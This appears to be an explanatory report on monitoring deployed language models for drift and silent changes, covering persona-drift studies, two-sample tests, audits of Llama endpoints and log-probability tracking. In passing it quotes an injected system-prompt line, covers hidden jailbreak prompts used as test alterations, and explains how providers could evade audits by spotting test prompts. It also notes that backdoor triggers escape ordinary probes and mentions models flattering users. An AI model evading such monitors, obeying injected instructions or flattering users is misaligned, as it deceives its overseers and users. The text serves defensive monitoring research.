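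*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) retested eight models with and without a described life event, such as "You have recently experienced job loss", to separate the event's effect from ordinary variation. The average change in a trait score was between 0.03 and 0.08 points without an event and between 0.11 and 0.24 with one. The event nearly doubled the change for GPT-5.5, from 0.064 to 0.123, but multiplied it by eight for Qwen2.5-14B. These shifts aren't faults, because a model that answers differently after reading about such an event is following its prompt.

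Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, collected three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and had GPT-4o score them on 26 traits, values and attitudes. About 73% of the variance was within persons, which they summarize as "state beats trait". This figure describes the Reddit users, though readers could easily mistake it for a finding about models. They also tested three models, which gave nearly the same answer whatever psychological profile the prompt attributed to the user, so a panicking student and a confident one would get much the same advice.

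Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, returned to the same posts and corrected for having only three per person. The share of variance between people, about 27% in the first paper, fell to about 1%. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If all users were alike, the averages of three posts would still vary by chance, with a third of the variance of single posts. Anyone who mistook this for real differences between people would put their share at

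$$\frac{1/3}{1 + 1/3} = 25\%$$

The 1% doesn't prove that people lack stable traits, either. The first paper scored every post in two ways, and the two scores for the same trait correlated at only about 0.06, so they are probably very noisy. With better measurements, Fleeson found that people's weekly averages correlate at about 0.9.

Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Reddit users from fixed written personas. Across five personality traits, 91% of the variance was between personas, or 80% when the prompt also mentioned the forum. With an explicit persona, the model's ratings were thus much steadier across contexts than those of the real users. This is encouraging for anyone monitoring a model whose system prompt assigns it a character.

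The wording of the prompt still mattered. In a second test, Haiku simulated people rating advertisements for a clinical trial, and Harry and Feng checked whether six effects ran in the same direction as in a published survey. Five did with the fixed personas alone, but none did after the researchers added one sentence about the advertisement's theme. Anyone monitoring a model should therefore start a new baseline after even a slight edit to a probe.

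### Long conversations

In their second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns and tested them at turns 6, 12 and 18. Across 1,370 conversations, average self-reports for the assigned personas changed by at most 0.2 points. Observer ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell by 3.5 points and those of the moderate one by 2.4. For the high persona, the drop was 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude. Scores for models with no assigned persona rose by 0.4.

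The decline is large enough to cause false alarms. With the spread that the researchers report, any gap above about 1.3 points would be significant in a comparison of 50 conversations rated at turn 6 with 50 rated at turn 18. The high persona fades enough that it would trigger an alarm almost every time. A monitor that samples live traffic could therefore raise a false alarm just because users had started having longer conversations.

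*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt loses influence as text accumulates after it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the ADHD researchers tested a simpler possibility, that a conversation may move on to subjects in which the persona has little chance to show.

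The researchers had five models play students in nine-turn conversations. When the partner improvised its questions, observer ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell by 4.0 points. When the partner followed a fixed script about lectures, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1. We can't tell from this difference whether the persona had really weakened in the improvised conversations. The researchers also warn that pointed questions may elicit the behavior mechanically, so a scripted measurement is steadier but less like ordinary use.

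A model's persona can fade over a long conversation even when the test questions stay the same. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten different lengths and asked the same test questions after each cut. As the conversations got longer, the answers became more like those of the same model with no persona, especially when the conversation consisted of everyday requests rather than questions about the character. The models also refused harmful requests more often as conversations went on, so a monitor counting refusals would have recorded a rise even though the system hadn't changed.

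Most deployed assistants have only their default persona, which can shift too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this inside three open models. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing, as it played hundreds of roles such as ghost, bard and consultant, and again as it answered normally. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

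$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is an average list of activations. The position of a reply along $v$ shows how close the model is to its default persona. The researchers then had other models act as users in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed near their default persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

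The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in a reply's position on this axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Drift therefore seems to be largely a response to what the user has just written. Anthropic's summary of the research, *assistant axis*, presents the measurement as a way to detect drift as it begins. Outsiders can't use it on a commercial endpoint because they don't have access to the model's activations.

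In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only the model's answers. They copied real coding sessions at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, and then discarded the copy, so the test never disturbed the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. When asked for its favorite programming language, for instance, Claude said it didn't have one after the filler but chose Python after a coding session. Another model scored each answer from 0 (not like a standard assistant) to 3 (fully like one).

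In the main test, 23 models answered at up to 12 points in a session of 1,242 turns, and 17 of them scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after filler. Four of the models show how differently they behave:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real coding session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

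Opus 4.1 had one of the most unusual personas in the study and one of the most stable, so it would be well suited to having its own baseline. Haiku's persona seemed more conventional but shifted much more. In September 2026 tests of newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly shifted at all.

Across all 57 sessions in the collection, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. It persisted when the software replaced earlier conversation with a summary. Assigned personas, by contrast, fade gradually. For this shift, whether the conversation is empty or full therefore matters more than the exact number of turns. Answers to "Who are you?" and similar questions barely changed, so a monitor that only asked a model to identify itself would miss most of the shift.

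The size of the shift is less certain than its existence. When Ding and colleagues had models from five developers grade the answers, the graders disagreed on whether the average shift was positive or negative, though they all ranked the same models above the others. The result was clearer in a test that didn't need a grader. When asked for a single computer command and nothing else, three of four Claude models typically wrote about seven times as much after the main coding session as after filler.

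### What a model reports and what it does

Self-reports may be the most repeatable of these measurements, but they can be a poor guide to behavior. With no persona, the models in *Stable Personas* reported ADHD symptoms averaging 14.7 points, while observers rated the symptoms in their writing at only 2.2 points. Self-reports can also change within a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), questionnaire scores varied by only 2% to 4% between conversations for five of six models, but rose during a neutral nine-exchange conversation for four of five.

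*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-reports predict behavior by giving 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. A monitor can't do much with these links because most are too weak to detect. Their direction matters little, since a monitor could learn each model's own pattern.

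In the same paper, instructions to be agreeable greatly raised the models' agreeableness scores but had no significant effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. This result matters more for monitoring than the first, because a questionnaire would have shown a large change in a model whose sycophancy was about the same. It is also plausible that a model could start flattering users, as GPT-4o did, while its questionnaire scores stayed the same.

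### Do personality tests measure anything in a model?

Some researchers object that these questionnaires don't measure a trait at all. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* that a model will always give some answer, and that anyone can average the answers into a score. If the score reflects a real trait, answers to related questions should rise and fall together. The researchers tested this using answers from 365 people and about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models.

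Human participants' answers to a standard questionnaire formed plausible groups, but when the researchers tried to fit the expected traits to the models' answers, the calculation gave an impossible result for GPT-3.5 and no result for GPT-4. On a second questionnaire, about traits such as cruelty and entitlement, neither model's answers showed any common factor. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every time, so the researchers couldn't analyze its answers at all. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites another problem, models' tendency to agree with statements that contradict each other.

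The experiment treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population of different people. If a model is more like one individual, its answers differ mainly by chance, and the analysis may have no variation in traits to find. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids it by comparing many models on questions written for language models. The answers fell into five consistent groups, including ones for boldness and deference, and models' scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. But these self-reports didn't match behavior well.

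A questionnaire can still be useful for monitoring even if much of the objection is correct. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes a test's reliability from its validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Finding out whether a model is conscientious requires both, but someone checking whether the model has changed can use any score that stays steady as long as the model stays the same, whatever that score measures.

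A useful score must be repeatable, but it must also change when the model changes in a way that matters. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were perfectly repeatable, but they might have stayed the same even if the model had developed a serious fault. A monitor can check for this by altering a test copy of the model, for instance by adding a line to its system prompt, and seeing which scores change. Questionnaire scores are easy to collect and may reveal an edited persona, but they are only weakly linked to behavior, so a steady score is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

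### What to put in the baseline

Observed behavior is a better basis for monitoring than a model's description of itself. A monitor can count how often a model abstains, measure how long its answers are, and check whether it obeys a simple formatting instruction, all without relying on another model's judgment. Subtler habits such as flattery need a grader, and the monitor should keep the grader and its instructions fixed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared 40 such traits in the answers of successive models. The largest difference between versions averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Gemini and Claude, which fits users' complaints that ChatGPT's personality had changed.

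Each time a probe is run, the context should be identical, including the system prompt, the probe's wording and its route to the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Thinking's test-retest reliability on one set of language puzzles was 95.9% through the API but 77.5% through the chatbot. The gap was usually much smaller, and Claude Haiku was slightly more repeatable through the chatbot on one test. A monitor should therefore measure variation on the route it watches.

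Conversation length needs the same treatment. The monitor can run each probe once in an empty conversation and again after a stored transcript of fixed length, and keep a separate baseline for each. Replaying a transcript gives the model the same text every time, whereas in a live conversation each reply affects the next. But the model's replies in the transcript were recorded earlier, so this method can miss a fault that builds up as the model responds to its own output. It could also have missed the 2026 caching bug in Claude Code, which occurred only after a session had been idle. To catch such faults, the monitor also needs some live conversations in the product itself, with a fixed script for the user's side and the same pauses each time.

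## Comparing fresh outputs with stored ones

A monitor who counts refusals and measures answer length will miss a change in anything else, as OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery. To avoid guessing in advance what will change, a monitor can store a sample of the model's answers, collect a fresh sample later, and use a two-sample test to check whether both came from the same distribution. Nobody has to decide which answers are good, because the baseline is whatever the model answered before, including its mistakes and odd habits.

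### Repeating a benchmark

Before these tests existed, people mostly looked for changes by giving a model the same tasks at two different times. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *You've Changed* (2025), by Dima, Foulds and colleagues, reports that the 2023 paper found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had improved on some tasks and become worse on others between two releases several months apart.

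Critics objected that OpenAI had openly released the two versions under different dates, so the paper hadn't caught a hidden change. They also pointed out that part of the decline came from formatting. The newer GPT-4 put markup around its code, and the paper's test counted that code as unable to run. A two-sample test would also have flagged the markup. It would have been right to, because a program that ran GPT-4's output directly would have stopped working, but the markup didn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

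Benchmarks have other weaknesses as change detectors. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that auditors usually make the model choose its most probable token at every step. This checks the model's first choices but not the full range of answers that users get when the software picks tokens at random. Benchmarks with short answers are also poor at detecting changes in long ones, such as summaries or programs. Dima and colleagues add that developers may have trained the model on the benchmark's questions, and that running a standard set of benchmarks can take thousands of GPU hours. Researchers have cut one popular benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100, but Dima and colleagues doubt that so few can reliably reveal a change.

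### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues compare the text itself. The monitor sends a fixed set of prompts several times each, stores the answers, and later does the same again. A function called a kernel then measures how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $L$ is the maximum length, and the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

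$$MMD = E[k(p, p')] + E[k(q, q')] - 2E[k(p, q)]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are two stored answers, $q$ and $q'$ are two fresh ones, and $E$ is an average over pairs. If the model hasn't changed, a fresh answer resembles the stored answers as much as they resemble one another, and the terms cancel. If it has changed, answers usually match less well across the two samples than within them.

Suppose a prompt asks for a three-word weather forecast, and each word is one token. The stored answers are "it may rain", "it may snow" and "it may rain". The fresh ones are "it will rain", "it will snow" and "it will rain". The three pairs of stored answers match in 2, 3 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33, and so do the three pairs of fresh answers. The nine pairs that combine a stored and a fresh answer match in 14 positions altogether, an average of 1.56. The MMD is therefore

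$$2.33 + 2.33 - 2 \times 1.56 \approx 1.56$$

To decide whether this is large, the monitor can shuffle the six answers, divide them into two groups of three, and recalculate. Only 2 of the 20 possible divisions, the real one and the same one with its groups swapped, give a value as high as 1.56. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a value at least as high as the real one, which is 0.10 here. With six answers, even a complete switch from "may" to "will" isn't significant at the 5% level, so a real test needs more answers. With several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

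In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages for up to 50 tokens each. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. A kernel that counted only identical answers did much worse, because two long answers are almost never identical.

The power depended heavily on the model. In this table, a 4-bit or 8-bit copy is one that stores each weight with that many binary digits instead of 32, and a watermarked copy produces text with a hidden statistical pattern that the provider can later recognize:

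| Model | 4-bit copy detected | 8-bit copy detected | Watermarked copy detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

Unchanged models triggered the test 4% to 7% of the time, so it was useless for detecting the 8-bit Gemma. Sampling more answers per prompt can help. In a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, going from 10 to 50 answers raised the detection rate for 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%.

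Larger changes were easier to detect. The test nearly always detected a temperature change from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5. It also detected every switch to a model from another family, but was less reliable for switches between Llama models. The fine-tuning results matter most to a monitor who doesn't know what to look for, because they show that the prompts don't have to concern the altered behavior. After Gao and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3 8B on programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text.

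The kernel's main defect is that it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answers "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, then changes to answering "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word is still as common in its position, so the expected MMD is zero even though every answer is different. This may be why the test had little power to distinguish a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one, while other two-sample tests succeeded once they had enough answers.

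### An audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They used a stricter significance level of 1% and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. They flagged 11, including all four at Amazon Bedrock and all four at Perplexity.

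Some differences were large. By MMD, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's version also gave less varied answers. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews with horror filmmakers, it gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the original's details varied.

The test sometimes flagged endpoints whose answers were no worse. It flagged Llama-3.1 8B at Fireworks, which solved 68% of a set of programming problems, compared with 67% for Meta's 32-bit version. Perplexity's endpoint for the same model solved 6%. Across endpoints, the MMD explained about 39% of the variance in the size of the accuracy difference, and accuracy could be higher or lower. A large MMD is therefore a good reason to read some of the answers.

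Passing was weak evidence that an endpoint was faithful. The audit's rules would never have flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and would have flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed with all four models. It had disclosed that it used quantization. According to the paper, no provider knew about the work before its release.

The audit needed Meta's weights, which anyone can download. Outsiders can't download the weights for Claude or GPT, so the baseline has to be the endpoint's own earlier answers. The calculation is the same, and shuffling requires no further answers from the old model. The comparison is worth repeating regularly, because Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes when they tracked log probabilities at 189 endpoints for over four months.

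### Quirks, traffic and ordinary days

A quirky model poses no special difficulty for a two-sample test. If ChatGPT Astra declines 63% of a set of Arctic questions in both samples, its refusals match as well across the samples as within them, so they add nothing to the MMD. Other models decline less often, but the test doesn't use that fact. Gao and colleagues did not find that creative prompts made testing harder, though they had expected they might because the answers vary more.

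Changes in what users ask are a problem unless the prompts are fixed. The test compares how often each combination of prompt and answer occurs:

$$\pi(x)P(y \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(x)Q(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs, and $P$ and $Q$ are the model's answer probabilities before and after. Probes keep $\pi$ the same on both sides. In live traffic, $\pi$ changes whenever users ask about new subjects, so the two products can differ even if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The Hamming test would also have few answers to compare, because it only uses answers to the same prompt and users rarely send exactly the same one twice.

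Even with fixed prompts, a model's behavior ordinarily varies from day to day. Suppose a healthy model hedges on 36% of the prompts on Monday and 40% on Tuesday because of server load. With 250 answers a day, a comparison of the two rates at the 5% level would raise an alarm about 15% of the time. With 10,000 a day, it would almost always raise one. The alarm would be correct, since the probabilities did differ, but it wouldn't indicate a fault. A monitor who collects large samples therefore has to decide how much difference to ignore.

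### Allowing for harmless differences

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with such an allowance built in. The method needs a function that scores each answer between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The monitor compares the baseline's scores with the current model's on the same prompts, one prompt or batch at a time.

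The evidence accumulates like a gambler's winnings. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of $W_0 = 1$ and updates it after each prompt:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ is the score of the baseline answer, $b'_t$ is the score of the current one, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline. If the two models differ, $\phi$ tends to give $b_t$ a higher value than $b'_t$, and the stake grows. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20, which gives a false positive rate of 5%.

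This limit holds because a monitor can't expect to make money when the distance between the two sets of scores is within the tolerance $\epsilon$. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest average gap in $\phi$ that any allowed network could achieve. If it is at most $\epsilon$, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which is never above 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to at most one in 20, however long the monitor continues.

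Suppose the stake typically grows by 5% per prompt without any tolerance. It would pass 20 and raise the alarm after 62 prompts. A tolerance of 0.0038 divides each multiplier by about 1.004 and delays the alarm to 67 prompts. A tolerance of 0.076 divides it by about 1.079, so the stake shrinks and the alarm probably never comes.

Richter and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models after training away their safety behavior, saving ten copies of each as training progressed. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 answers, they detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the copies closest to the original. The more a copy had changed, the fewer answers they needed, often only hundreds. In their main check of unchanged models, false alarms stayed below 5%.

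They then used the tolerance to test whether harmless-looking training had made Llama 3 more toxic. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 at its normal settings and Llama 3 with a different temperature and other sampling settings. All five copies trained on unrelated tasks exceeded it. The most toxic copy, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

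A poorly chosen tolerance can hide an important change. For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the difference made by adding a few examples to the prompt. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the test nearly always detected a switch to Aya, a model designed for many languages, within 100 answers. With the 70-billion version, adding examples made a much larger difference, and the test didn't detect a switch to a larger Aya after 600 answers, even though Aya's average translation score was about 50% higher than Llama's without the examples.

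When a model is quirky, the natural tolerance for a monitor is the distance between the model's outputs on different healthy days. This serves the same purpose as the reference change value, because it comes from the model's own variation. But the estimated distance can change with the amount of data. In one case study, it kept growing as Richter and colleagues gave the network more data, so a monitor should estimate the tolerance with about as many answers as the test will use.

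The method's greatest limitation is that someone has to choose a score that captures the change. A toxicity score would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, and nobody has a dependable score for deception. The test can handle several scores at once, and random errors in a score only slow detection. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, since ordinary prompts may never contain the trigger.

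### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, but the auditor must have a trusted copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the copy, then finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the copy's.

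The ranking depends on how unexpected an answer is under the trusted copy. At each position in the answer, the copy orders all possible tokens from most to least probable, so a token in 500th place is very unexpected. The score is the average logarithm of the places of the answer's tokens. Zhu and colleagues chose this score because, of the five they compared, it best separated a model from its altered versions.

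If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's answers, so the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures departures from this even spread:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th smallest of $n$ ranks, and $e_i$ is where it would lie if the ranks were evenly spaced. With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02. An endpoint whose answers are consistently surprising might have ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. These give 0.61, which is above the 5% threshold of about 0.46.

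Zhu and colleagues imagined a provider that sends only some of its requests to an altered model. They measured each test's power as that share rose from 0 to 100% and averaged the results, so a test that produced only 5% false alarms would score about 0.05. Both tests in this table had 100 answers from the endpoint:

| Alteration | Rank test | Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
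| 4-bit Llama | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit Mistral | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit Gemma | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit Llama | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 8-bit Mistral | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8-bit Gemma | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The first row covers three prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, each added secretly to Mistral and Gemma. The rank test did best in all six cases, though a simpler comparison of the same scores came close, with 0.85 to 0.87. No method reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, and programming and mathematics prompts didn't help. Gao and colleagues had the same difficulty with 8-bit Gemma, so the copy probably behaves too much like the original to be detected reliably, at least on everyday prompts.

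The comparison is fair if only the number of answers from the endpoint matters. But the rank test also used 10,000 answers from the trusted copy, while the MMD test used ten prompts instead of the 25 that Gao and colleagues normally used. They had found that the MMD test's power rises with the number of prompts.

In tests of commercial endpoints, the rank test and MMD mostly agreed. They disagreed about Mistral at Hugging Face, where MMD flagged every sample and the rank test flagged 19%. MMD compared the answers position by position, and a missing space at the start of each answer had shifted every later character by one. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged 21%. Someone checking whether Hugging Face served the right weights would consider the first result a false alarm. But if an endpoint stopped including the space, that would be a real, though trivial, change in the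 deployed model.

The rank test compares each answer with the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt, so it also works on real users' questions, even if they change from month to month. For Claude or GPT, however, nobody outside the company has a trusted copy. An outside monitor could still store 100 answers to each of a set of fixed prompts and rank each new answer among them by length. The ranks would be spread evenly if the model hadn't changed, but the test would detect only changes in length.

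### Measuring style

Dima and colleagues measure length along with other features of style, so their method comes closest of the four to measuring a persona. They use software that counts words and scores how positive a text sounds, how varied its vocabulary is, and how easy it is to read. Some features come from LIWC, a program that relates word choice to psychology. Its "Clout" score, for example, estimates the writer's social standing from pronouns, since people of higher status tend to write "we" and "you" more and "I" less.

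For each feature, they compare the two samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

$F_1(x)$ is the share of stored answers with a value of $x$ or less, $F_2(x)$ is the same share for fresh answers, and $D$ is the largest gap between the two. If 30% of the stored answers but 45% of the fresh ones have at most 100 words, $D$ is at least 0.15. With $n$ answers in each sample, the 5% threshold is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.19 for 100 answers and 0.14 for 200. A $D$ of 0.15 is therefore significant with 200 answers per sample but not with 100.

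Dima and colleagues generated 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five older OpenAI models. Word count and the share of long words separated the models well, while Clout and the frequency of common verbs were less reliable. They also mixed texts from two models to imitate a model changing while the monitor is still collecting answers, and compared samples whose mixtures differed slightly. With 22,000 texts, word count detected a 3% difference every time and a 2% difference in 84% of cases, but never a 1% difference, while Clout failed even at 10%. Counting words worked better than using psychological features such as Clout, which may sound closer to personality.

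Under this formula, detecting small differences takes very large samples. If a fault affects 1% of answers, $D$ can't exceed 0.01 on average, even if every faulty answer is longer than every healthy one. Reaching the threshold would take about 37,000 answers in each sample. Claude's misrouting in August 2025 was even rarer at first, and most of the affected answers probably looked ordinary, so this method would have had almost no chance of detecting it.

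The method works much better when a change affects every answer slightly. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then added the line "Ignore the following: You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." to its system prompt. Individual reviews still looked normal, but their average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test detected this change with very high statistical confidence. Given the spread they report, about 200 reviews from each version would usually have been enough to detect it by simply comparing averages.

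Another version of the line called the model the "brightest and happiest", and the average fell again, to 0.48. The test can therefore detect a change even when the direction of the shift is misleading about what changed, since a monitor who saw gloomier reviews would be unlikely to suspect an instruction about happiness.

With 11 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, an unchanged model would trigger at least one alarm about 43% of the time. Dima and colleagues account for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Even with this stricter threshold, the combined features always detected a 3% difference between mixtures of 22,000 texts. A monitor who can't predict which part of a persona will change can therefore test all the features and lose little power.

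### Dishonest providers and newer tests

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared ways of catching providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. They concluded that statistical tests on text need many queries and fail to detect subtle substitutions, and the results for 8-bit copies support this conclusion. According to Zhu and colleagues, the paper also shows that a provider can escape detection by substituting the cheaper model at random, or by recognizing benchmark questions and answering them with the advertised model.

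This conclusion is too pessimistic for someone who is mainly worried about accidents, because a caching bug isn't designed to detect test prompts and handle them correctly. A dishonest provider could spot repeated prompts, since they stand out from normal traffic. The rank test avoids this by sending ordinary questions once each, though Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

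Several newer methods keep the two-sample approach but change what they compare. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test for relays, services that pass users' requests on to other companies' models. It cites research on which numbers models choose when asked for a random one, the same habit that the web page for checking GPT-6 Astra relied on. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) suits monitoring better because it follows one endpoint over time. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measures the distance between old and new embeddings. A missing space should affect this distance much less than it would affect a comparison of characters.

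*AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools an AI agent chooses. It gives the agent fixed tasks and records which of a few options it takes in each. Because the list of options is short, the test can count exact matches, which would rarely occur in long texts. The MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the old and new frequencies of each option, so with enough samples the test can detect any change in those frequencies. If an agent used to read a file before editing it in 70% of runs of one task and now does so in 50%, the result for that task is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. A stored record of such choices could have been used to test the 2026 complaint that Claude Code was editing files it hadn't read.

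## Probes that react to very small changes

Comparing whole answers is a weak way to find subtle changes, because an answer shows only the sampled tokens, not their probabilities. If a fault lowers a token's probability from 30% to 27%, a monitor counting that token needs about 3,500 answers from before the fault and 3,500 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Some endpoints also return token probabilities, in which case a handful of requests can be enough.

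### One letter in, one token out

In log-probability tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues developed, the monitor sends the prompt "x" and asks for a single token. The endpoint returns the token and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable candidates. The monitor repeats the request several times, stores the results, and later does the same again. The test statistic is the average gap between the old and new values:

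$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in the stored responses, $\bar{b}_i$ is its average in the fresh ones, and $n$ is the number of different tokens in either set. If a token is missing from a response, the monitor uses the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher.

Suppose the log probabilities of three tokens averaged −0.60, −1.20 and −2.30 last week and average −0.56, −1.31 and −2.33 today. The gaps are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.03, so $S$ is 0.06. The second token's probability has fallen from 30% to 27%, the same drop as before. If its log probability usually fluctuates by about 0.02 between identical requests, ten requests at each time show the drop clearly. The monitor decides whether 0.06 is large overall using the shuffling test that Gao and colleagues applied to whole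 answers.

The prompt "x" works even though it has no connection to the change that the monitor is looking for, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the answers to unrelated prompts too. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest raised the ROC AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest. As with the tests on whole answers, a strange persona does not prevent detection, and a single letter gives the model little occasion to hedge or flatter.

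### A benchmark of small changes

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, ranging from barely different to badly damaged. The alterations are ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning (which trains only a small set of added weights), deleting some of the weights, and adding random noise to them. The fine-tuning examples are ordinary conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already write, which makes the change hard to spot.

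The researchers applied this to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed their probes with simulated user traffic so that the log probabilities would fluctuate as they do on a real server. Each test compared ten answers per prompt from the original with ten from the altered copy. For comparison, they ran model equality testing and 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

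| Method | ROC AUC | Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

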